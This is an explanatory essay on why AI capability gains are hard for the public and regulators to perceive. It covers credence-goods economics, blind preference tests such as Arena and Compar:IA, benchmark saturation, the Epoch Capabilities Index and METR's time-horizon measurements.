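# How publics and regulators can track AI capability gains they cannot perceive directly

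## When capability can no longer be judged by use

In the first years of public AI chatbots, anyone could roughly track their progress by typing in a few questions and comparing the answers with those of the previous version. This method stops working when the improvements are in tasks that few people give the systems and even fewer can evaluate. Citizens, legislators and regulators then have to rely on specialists, many of whom work for the companies that build the systems, and they cannot fully check what the specialists tell them. Car owners and hospital patients have long been in a similar position, and economists have a theory about it.

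### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when the buyer can find out their quality. The buyer can judge a search good before the purchase, as when a shopper tries on a coat, and an experience good afterwards, as when somebody opens a bottle of wine. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Darby and Karni added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Their standard example is repair work. A garage replaces a part and the car runs again, but the owner still does not know whether the old part needed replacing.

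Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, start from the folk advice to have the mechanic put the old part in the trunk. The part proves that he replaced something, but the owner can tell whether the replacement was necessary only if they know what a worn part looks like. So the obstacle is often expense or missing knowledge, and it differs from buyer to buyer. They cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This is consistent with the idea that surgeons recommend fewer doubtful operations to people who can question them, though doctors' families may also be healthier.

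The same AI system can be an experience good for one request and a credence good for another. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a polite email to her landlord about a broken boiler. The chatbot is an experience good for this task because she can read the draft and tell within a minute whether it is better than what last year's chatbot would have written. If she then asks whether a clause in her lease is enforceable, the chatbot is a credence good. Its reply is just as fluent and cites a statute, but she cannot judge whether it is correct without a lawyer. Waiting for the outcome may not help either, because the landlord might back down to avoid an argument even if the law is on his side.

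The technology analyst Benedict Evans described this problem in *Are better models better?* in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. ChatGPT gave a wrong number, then a different wrong number with a link to the right document, and it still failed after he supplied the document and told it where to look. He could tell only because he had looked the figure up. The mistake bothered him less than having, in his words, "no way to know without doing all the work myself".

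As AI systems make fewer mistakes, further improvements become harder for users to notice. If one system answers 98% of questions correctly and its successor answers 99.5%, the successor makes a quarter as many errors. But a user who asked the older system 50 questions and checked every answer would have about a 36% chance of finding no mistakes.

### What a test measures

Capability here means what an AI system can do when it is set up well and tries, rather than what it usually does. A capability gain is an increase in capability from one system or date to the next. Specialists call the setup elicitation, which means prompting, equipping and funding a system so that a test shows its full capability. Lovely (2025), in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, gives much of the credit for progress in 2024 to "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools and take many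 steps on its own. A capability gain can therefore occur without a new model.

A test result is therefore also usually a lower bound on what a system can do. In November 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of AI agents with human experts on new machine-learning tasks. The agents did better when each side had two hours. The median engineer did better when both had longer, though even at eight hours the best agents beat well over a third of the experts. METR added that it had made only a limited effort to set the agents up, and that "we strongly expect better elicitation to result in much better performance".

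Most measurements of AI come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare systems. SWE-Bench, for instance, tests whether systems can repair real faults in open-source software. Lovely reports that the top score on a verified version of it rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. When scores rise this fast, a benchmark soon saturates, meaning that the best systems score so high, or so alike, that it no longer separates them. *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting* (Piper, 2025) describes this happening to several well-known tests, including MMLU, a broad examination, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A casual user who tries the same few questions on each new chatbot is also using a small benchmark, and it probably saturated some time ago.

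### Where the mechanic is a poor model

A company that builds AI systems knows more about its product than any outsider, earns more if outsiders think well of the product, and supplies much of the evidence they use to judge it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke observes that test scores affect share prices, and he is fairly confident that no big AI company would release a model unless it beat the competition on some set of tests. A buyer therefore learns little from the strong scores that accompany every release.

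Measuring an AI capability gain differs from diagnosing a car because the result is the same for everyone who asks. A mechanic's diagnosis tells one customer what one car needs. One sound measurement of an AI system could serve everybody, but no single user has much reason to pay for it. People who don't buy AI products need the measurement too. A car owner who distrusts a garage can refuse the repair and go elsewhere, and economists' formal models of honest and dishonest experts include that option. Someone who has never used a chatbot can't avoid AI's effect on her trade or her country's security by declining to subscribe.

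Another branch of the literature on credence goods fits AI capability better. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) note in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that some economists use the term for goods whose buyers know exactly what they want but cannot see whether they got it, such as organic food, tuna from dolphin-friendly boats and low-emission electricity. Similarly, a legislator can say quite precisely what she wants to know about an AI system, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in banking software, but she cannot find out by chatting with it.

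The AI case is harder than either branch in one respect. In the theory, a mechanic who has looked at a car knows what is wrong with it, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately leave aside experts who differ in their skill at diagnosis. Developers can't be that certain about their own systems because elicitation is never complete, so they can underreport a capability in good faith.

### An experiment with a biased adviser

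*Algorithmic advice as a credence good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) tested whether people can judge a machine adviser by using it. The 1,263 online participants had sixty seconds to guess the number of dots in a picture, which contained between 942 and 3,084. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. They did this sixteen times, with a new picture each time, and earned more the closer their guesses were.

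The algorithm was deliberately flawed. It counted the dots in three patches near the edge of the picture and scaled up. Because the dots were concentrated towards the middle, its estimates were far too low. One group of participants received only the estimates. A second also saw an explanation, with the patches drawn on the picture. A third learned the true number after every round, and a fourth got both the explanation and the true number.

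Biermann and colleagues measured distances on a logarithmic scale. Converted into ordinary ratios, the average gaps look like this (a factor of 2 means a guess twice as high or half as high as the figure in question):

| What participants received | Gap between final guess and the algorithm's estimate | Gap between final guess and the true number |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | factor of 1.5 | factor of 2.5 |
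| Estimates and explanation | factor of 2.3 | factor of 3.5 |
| Estimates and true answers | factor of 2.0 | factor of 1.6 |
| Estimates, explanation and true answers | factor of 2.6 | factor of 2.2 |

Participants who saw only the algorithm's estimates moved their guesses towards them in all sixteen rounds. As a group they never learned to discount the estimates, although some wrote afterwards that the numbers had seemed low. The explanation made people trust the algorithm less, but they had nothing better to use instead, and their guesses got no closer to the truth. Seeing the true answers did help. A cluster of absurdly low guesses accounts for part of the explanation's apparent harm, so Biermann and colleagues claim only that explaining did not help.

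The 2022 version of *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025) concluded that people in this setting could not verify the algorithm's quality, and that its advice had traits of a credence good. The 2025 revision moves that argument to an appendix and warns that it depends heavily on the task. This caution seems right. Among participants who saw only the estimates, the biased algorithm was still closer to the truth than the average first guess in 14 of 16 rounds, so relying on it was not foolish.

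The finding about feedback is better supported. The revision adds 302 participants who saw pictures that alternated between a type the algorithm handled well and a type it handled badly. These participants had both the explanation and the true answers, and they followed the algorithm more closely on the pictures it handled well. People can apparently judge an adviser sensibly when they learn the right answers, but in the credence uses of AI they mostly do not learn them. The participants also judged only one fixed algorithm, so the experiment does not show whether people would notice that a new version was better than the old one.

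### Who needs to believe what

A user choosing a product needs to know whether it does her own tasks well enough for the price. A general ranking may not tell her, since a model can be good at Python and struggle with other programming languages, as Goedecke notes. She acts on a bad answer or wastes a subscription if she overrates the system, and keeps doing work by hand that it could have done if she underrates it. Most of the harm from either mistake falls on her, and she can usually change her mind the next month.

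Voters need a rough idea of how fast AI capability is rising and whether it will affect work, schooling or security soon enough to outrank other issues on the ballot, but they don't need to know which product leads. If their estimate is too low, preparation starts late. Lovely reports a common view among both supporters and opponents of regulation that the US federal government will impose no binding rules on AI without a galvanising incident. If the public cannot see the trend, its government is left waiting for such an incident. If the estimate is too high, rules keep useful products off the market, money is spent on a danger that is still far off, and voters pay less attention to the next warning because the last one was a false alarm.

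The regulator has the narrower task of deciding whether a particular system has crossed a line set by the rules. If she misses a crossing, a dangerous system goes on sale without the safeguards that the rules require. If she announces one that has not happened, she delays a harmless product and loses standing with the courts and the industry. She will seldom be certain, so how sure she has to be depends on how much harm each error would do. Let *M* be the harm from a missed crossing, *F* the harm from a false alarm, and *p* the probability that the system has crossed the line. Acting has the lower expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, she should act at any probability above 10%.

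The rule is only as good as the probability the regulator puts into it, so her advisers' forecasts need to be calibrated. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. If her advisers say 3% in cases where the real frequency is 15%, she will let through systems that the rule would have stopped had she used the correct figure.

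### Invisible progress or slowing progress

By the end of 2024 many people who followed AI thought it had stalled. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains, and the press reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that no large laboratory had made "a convincing leap forward" since GPT-4, the OpenAI model that had impressed many people in 2023.

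Lovely's essay, which TIME published on 8 January 2025, was an early statement of the opposite case for general readers. It argued that progress had moved to where most people could not see it. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest set of graduate-level science questions. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 overtook human experts on them, and in December o3 improved on o1. Few people noticed, because few do graduate-level science and ordinary users still met chatbots that could not count the letters in "strawberry". Lovely feared that the public and policymakers would stop paying attention as a result. In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), Lovely admitted having predicted the previous June, before changing position, that the next generation of models would disappoint.

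The essay was itself an example of the problem it described. It originally cited Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, who reported in a study that materials scientists discovered 44% more materials with AI assistance. MIT disowned the study after a confidential review, and TIME removed the reference. Few readers of a news magazine could have recognized on their own that the study was unreliable.

Seven months later OpenAI released GPT-5, and many users were unimpressed. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport took their reaction as a sign that AI progress was slowing. He argued that the biggest gains had come from pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and that pre-training was now yielding less. In his account, developers had turned to post-training, which refines a pre-trained model for particular kinds of task, and this raised benchmark scores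 and produced modestly better products. The critic Gary Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful than the 2024 ones. Newport also mentioned a petition by more than 4,000 users to bring back the older GPT-4o, but that is weak evidence about capability, since people can prefer a less capable assistant for its manner.

Lovely and Newport were both explaining why a new chatbot felt much like the old one. Lovely thought that everyday use no longer revealed real gains, while Newport thought that benchmarks were measuring gains of little practical worth. They agreed that the improvements had become more specialised, but disagreed about whether specialised improvements would add up to something that changed how people work.

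Newport was right that the steps between models had become small, but he expected their effects to be small too, and in programming they became large about three months after he wrote. Willison (2026) dates the change to November 2025 and attributes it to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose incremental improvement carried them "across an invisible capability line" and made much harder coding problems feasible. Fowler (2026) reports in *November Inflection* that he wrote his last lines of code by hand around that time, after almost four decades as a programmer, and has left the writing to AI since. He credits both the model and the software around it.

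Programmers were well placed to notice because they run the code and see whether it works, the feedback that Biermann and colleagues found to matter. Even so, they had only a rough sense of which system was ahead. In a talk on large language models (LLMs), *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) counted five changes of the "best" model that November and said that the judgment depended mostly on vibes. Outside programming, fewer people had a chance to see any change. In February 2026 Willison quoted Evans on the many users who open a chatbot a couple of times a week at most and cannot think what to do with it on an average day. OpenAI speaks of a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them. Evans suspects that the phrase serves to obscure the lack of a clear market for the product. That may be so, but the lack of a market would not make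 the models any less capable.

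## Testing what people can still tell apart

Much of the argument in 2025 over whether AI had stalled rested on impressions, and even the programmers who noticed the change that November ranked the systems largely by feel. A regulator can test how reliable such impressions are by showing people the work of two systems without telling them which is which. If people pick the newer system well over half the time, their impressions are still some evidence about capability. If they do no better than chance, they could miss an improvement.

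### Making the comparison blind

The organisers begin with tasks from real use, such as a random draw from last month's requests to a chatbot. Goedecke points out in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* that enthusiasts tend to pick trick questions instead, and that strong models fail some of these for no obvious reason. Both systems then do every task with the same tools and time limits. The organisers remove names and other giveaways and toss a coin to decide which answer goes on the left. The judge reads both and chooses left, right or "no difference".

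The French government has run a public service of this kind, Compar:IA, since October 2024. Users type a question, see two anonymous answers, continue the conversation if they like, then vote for one or declare a tie. They learn which system wrote each answer only after voting. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes that named a winner. The answer in the first position won 49.94% of them, so position made no difference. The service is a little less strict than a laboratory test because users had chosen the two systems themselves in 19% of these votes.

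Lay people and specialists should judge in separate panels. In the earlier example, a tenant asks whether a clause in her lease is enforceable. If tenants prefer the newer system's answers 50% of the time and housing lawyers prefer them 70% of the time, the answers have probably improved in ways tenants cannot see. If both panels are split 50-50, either the answers have not improved or the lawyers cannot see the improvement either. Only questions with known answers can show which is true.

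Specialists need a lot of time to judge answers because they have to work through each problem. Goedecke tests a new model on problems he is solving himself, since otherwise he couldn't tell whether its solutions were good. A lawyer who skims each answer for thirty seconds may judge it no better than a tenant without legal training.

### How many comparisons it takes

Detecting a small preference takes many votes. Tests usually use a 5% significance level and 80% power. A 5% significance level means that if people cannot tell the systems apart, the test will wrongly indicate a preference one time in twenty. Power of 80% means that the test will detect a real preference of a given size four times in five.

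Let *p* be the true share of judges who pick the better system. With *n* votes, the observed share has a standard error of about 1/(2√*n*). To meet both conditions, the edge *p* − 0.5 has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ 1.96 / (*p* − 0.5)²

| Share picking the better system | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 49 |
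| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of votes needed. The formula also assumes independent votes. A hundred votes each from 49 people are less informative than one vote each from 4,900 people, because each person brings the same tastes to every vote. If half the judges answer "no difference", the organisers also need twice as many comparisons to get the same number of decisive votes.

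Changes in the rate of rare errors are even harder to detect. Suppose an update cuts a chatbot's error rate from 1% to 0.5%, and a user makes 100 requests a month and checks every answer. She would expect one mistake a month from the old version and one every two months from the new. But if she compares one month of each, there is a 53% chance that the new version will make at least as many mistakes as the old one. To detect the difference at the standard above, she would need about 4,700 requests to each version, or almost four years with each. On a service that handles 100 million requests a day, the same update would prevent half a million errors in a day.

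A blind comparison of these two versions needs far fewer judgments if it includes a "no difference" button. Both answers are correct for about 985 requests in 1,000. If judges who see no difference must choose anyway, and choose at random, the better version wins 50.25% of the votes and the test needs about 314,000 comparisons. If they can say "no difference", only about 15 comparisons in 1,000 produce a winner, but the better version wins two-thirds of those, so about 4,500 comparisons are enough. These figures optimistically assume that the judges catch every error and have no other reason to prefer one answer.

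### Pictures that pass for photographs

Image generators are a good test of the limits of perception because anybody can judge a picture and the right answer is known. Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* reports results from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. US adults identified pictures from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, and pictures from models released since 2025 54% of the time. If people recognise some pictures outright and guess the rest correctly half the time, they recognised about 42% of the early pictures and about 8% of the recent ones.

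Accuracy varies between experiments, and the choice of pictures explains a lot of the variation. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, also found 54% accuracy among 165 website users, but deliberately chose difficult images. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, a Microsoft study with over 12,500 participants, found 62% accuracy overall, with portraits the easiest and landscapes much harder. In an experiment with 50,444 participants, Hullman and Groh (2025) found that accuracy depended on how complex the scene was, how long people could look, and whether a person had hand-picked the AI images. The fall from 71% to 54% is therefore more informative than either number alone, provided the older and newer pictures were equally typical of their generators.

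Natural talent for recognizing faces helps only a little. TechSpot describes a test of AI-generated faces in which 36 "super-recognizers", people with exceptional memory for faces, did only slightly better than 89 ordinary participants. Both groups were equally overconfident. Training may help more. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that researchers at the Australian National University taught people to look for six characteristics of AI-generated faces, after which some reached near-perfect accuracy. Knowing what to look for can therefore improve detection a little, at least for faces and until the next generator arrives.

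The Epoch figures are evidence that models have become better at making pictures that look like photographs. They don't show whether the same companies' models have become better at chemistry or at writing software. The test also can't measure further improvement once people score 50%, because a better generator will get the same result.

Goedecke thinks something similar happens with conversation, and uses chess to explain it. He isn't a strong player and would lose to a program from the early 1980s. Judging only by his own games, he would conclude that chess programs stopped improving around then, although modern ones have about double the rating. If he is right, users should see fast progress until a system matches them at a task, and then an apparent plateau. They would see the same plateau if progress had stopped, so the feeling that AI has stalled is poor evidence either way.

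### Leaderboards built from votes

The largest blind comparison of AI systems is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed systems and vote. According to Contrary Research, the site reveals the names only after the vote and discards votes cast after people have seen them.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank things from paired contests. Each system gets a rating *R*, and the model assumes that

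P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400))

A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. The site can therefore compare two systems that have rarely met by using their results against others. If one system is rated 100 points above another, it is expected to win 64% of the votes between them. The average rating is arbitrary, so only the gaps between ratings are meaningful.

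On 22 November 2026 the *Text Arena* (2026) ranking drew on 9.24 million votes for 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of second place and 26 ahead of tenth. By the rating formula, the leader should win 51% of its votes against the runner-up and 53.7% against the tenth-placed model. Confirming the leader's edge over the runner-up from direct contests alone would take nearly 20,000 votes. On software and IT prompts, the top two models were one point apart, which implies a split of 50.1% to 49.9%. Voters can still see large differences. The leader should beat Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, 78% of the time.

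Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had already measured by early 2026, scored 1,503 points on the site's ranking, and the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,502. The site describes the ranking as a test of everyday chat, and the older model may be as good for that purpose. But anyone using the ranking to track Anthropic's progress over those months would have concluded that there was none.

When both answers are good enough, voters choose on other grounds. *VisionArena* (2024), which applied the method to questions about images, suggested that users may fall back on style when both descriptions are reasonable. Arena's own 2024 estimate, which *RSI Arena* (2026) reprints, implies that when two systems are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of the votes. That is a far bigger advantage than first place now has over second.

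Arena deals with this through style control, which has been its default since May 2025. It adds differences in length, headers, lists and bold text to its statistical model, so that the ratings estimate how people would vote if both answers had the same style. For the French votes, Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted for vocabulary and sentence structure. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and a more varied vocabulary with 17% higher odds. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

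Comparisons with outside benchmarks by Zilinskas and colleagues did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability any better than the unadjusted one. A longer answer may be longer because it is more complete, in which case the adjustment discounts quality as well as padding. They recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right. A reader can take a system's movement between the two as a rough measure of how much its place depends on presentation.

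Developers can also influence the ranking directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million votes and found that Arena had let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating would be about 10 points too high on average, purely by chance.

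Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had together received 30%. The data are valuable because developers can train on them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test set of Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

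Arena's operators disputed the paper's figures and denied that a developer is treated unfairly when a rival chooses to submit more versions. This responds to the charge of favouritism but not to the statistical problem that the best of 27 scores is inflated, even if every company may submit 27. Singh and colleagues propose permanently publishing every score, which would deal with that problem.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

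Practice does not always solve the problem. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial METR ran that year with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, each about two hours long, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

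The developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts had also wrongly predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers logged the measured times themselves, so they had recorded the evidence against their own impression, but they lacked a comparison. A programmer can see whether her code runs, but because she does each task only once, she never finds out how long it would have taken the other way.

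This result applies to early-2025 tools in an unusually demanding setting, where projects averaged over a million lines of code and reviewers were strict. The uncertainty was also wide, with a slowdown anywhere from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would not help in the same setting.

Later models apparently did help. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing from the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they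 did not want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

METR calls these data "very weak evidence" about the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the study. The trial needed developers willing to work without AI, who became harder to find as the tools improved. Many developers now also run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any single task is hard to define. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis that deliberately leaned towards high figures, estimated time savings of 5% to 25%, depending on the context.

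Even a programmer who judges her own speed correctly may not notice the extra work she creates for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data the company Faros AI gathered from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster.

METR still asks people for their impressions. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked respondents how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR has some reasons to think these estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, possibly because they had the 2025 trial in mind.

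## Reading benchmarks, capability indices and time horizons

Specialists who measure AI mostly give systems tasks with known solutions instead of relying on impressions. Their results usually reach the public as a score on one benchmark, a position on an index that combines many benchmarks, or a time horizon, which measures capability by how long the tasks a system can complete would take a person. Although a legislator can't repeat the tests, she can learn what each number means and when to distrust it.

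### Whether a benchmark still separates the best systems

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 documents in which major developers reported on their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that were well documented and in regular use, and added some from the research literature to fill gaps, for a final sample of 60.

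They count a benchmark as saturated only if the top scores are both too close to tell apart and near the highest that anyone can expect. To measure closeness, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, the amount by which such a gap typically varies by chance. If the result is *R*, then

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the best and fifth-best systems score the same and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation.

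That count depends on a cautious assumption about chance. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the best system scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. Akhtar and colleagues count the 1,000 questions as about 32 (the square root), so that the size of the test does not dominate the index. This gives a standard error of about 7 points and an index of 0.93, near the top of the scale. Counting all 1,000 questions would give a standard error of 1.3 points and an index of 0.09, which they would class as low.

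The index also gives the same high value to a test that systems have nearly maxed out and to one that is still too hard, because five systems can score close together at 95% or at 10%. Akhtar and colleagues call the second case stagnation and acknowledge that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice, since nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. For most purposes, though, a reader can look at the scores, because systems clustered at 10% still have plenty of room to spread out.

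Some designers keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them. This did not make tests last longer in the sample, where the 8 private benchmarks were about as saturated as the 52 public ones, though a moderate benefit could have gone undetected in such a small group. The finding doesn't count against using secrecy to keep memorised answers out of the scores, because a secret test also becomes saturated when systems learn to answer its questions without having seen them.

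Tests made by experts lasted longer than crowdsourced ones. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, both designed by experts, remained unsaturated despite long exposure. But the crowdsourced tests were older on average, and the researchers warn that age may explain part of the difference. Larger tests also held up better, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

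Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. A plateau near the maximum score, even on a recent benchmark, is therefore poor evidence that AI has stopped improving.

### How an index joins many benchmarks

If tests stay useful for only a few years, no single test can track a decade of progress. A system can also look much more capable on one test than on another. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

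The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each system has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A system whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Its expected score increases along an S-shaped logistic curve as its capability rises above that difficulty.

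Suppose testers have run two systems on three tests, and only the middle test is common to both:

| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test | Average of known scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 88% | 50% | not run | 69% |
| System B | not run | 73% | 27% | 50% |

B is the more capable system, and its average is much lower than A's only because it took a harder test. We can place both systems on one scale by setting the steepness to 1 for every test and A's capability to 0. A scored 50% on the middle test, so that test's difficulty is also 0. A's 88% on the easy test puts that test's difficulty at −2. B's 73% on the middle test puts B's capability at 1, above A's, and its 27% on the hard test puts that test's difficulty at 2.

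The scale also predicts the missing scores. B should get about 95% on the easy test, and A should get about 12% on the hard one. If A got 40% on the hard test, a single scale would fit these systems badly. Epoch AI fits all its systems and benchmarks at once in this way, also estimates the steepness, and requires at least four benchmark results for each system. New results can slightly shift the ratings of old systems.

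The index's scale is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted benchmark scores unchanged. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Differences between index values are more meaningful than the values themselves, and Epoch intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this holds only if every benchmark follows a logistic curve. Another S-shaped curve might fit the benchmark scores about as well, and it would stretch some differences and shrink others while leaving the ranking mostly intact. The index is therefore better evidence of which system is ahead than of whether progress has sped up.

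A general index can also hide differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable led 167 to 164. A legislator worried about cyberattacks on banks would do better to use Epoch's separate cybersecurity index, which includes many tests the general one leaves out.

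*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, suggested using it to detect a sudden acceleration in capability, such as one that AI-automated research might cause. Epoch AI later looked for an acceleration across several measures and found one on three of them, concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields are natural targets for training because computers can check answers automatically, and Epoch warned that progress elsewhere might not have sped up as much.

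### Capability in hours of human work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, proposed measuring AI capability in a familiar unit, the time a task takes a human. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

METR hires skilled programmers to attempt each task, usually about four times in all, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of its tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's figure instead. AI systems then make several attempts at the same tasks and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to each system's results. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, then

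ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

Here *a* reflects the strength of the system, and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50% the left-hand side is 0. At 80% it is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the task has to be shorter:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−1.39/*b*)

If the slope *b* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), an internet forum post, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The formula gives 28 minutes for the 80% horizon, close to METR's figure. The base of the logarithm matters when comparing published slopes. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, a slope of 0.6 would mean that the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

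At 99% success, the same curve would shorten GPT-5's horizon to about 40 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them properly would take many more tasks, including very short ones. The rough figure still shows how much the success rate matters. A company that checks every result might give GPT-5 a two-hour job, while one that can't tolerate errors might not trust it with a one-minute job.

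METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings of time horizons. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a two-hour task might take less time for someone who already knew the project.

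Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A system's horizon can therefore jump from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth on the chart.

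METR's time horizon trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks. If it did, the true doubling time could be different.

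### When the long tasks run out

To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the system often fails. For example, the longest tasks in a suite might be 20 tasks of about 10 hours each, with *b* again 0.6. If a system completes 12 of them, the curve gives a horizon of 16 hours. If it completes 15, the horizon is 36 hours. Completing three more tasks therefore more than doubles the estimate, and the suite has no tasks long enough to check either estimate.

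METR had tried to stay ahead of this problem. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals for recent models. By April, however, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

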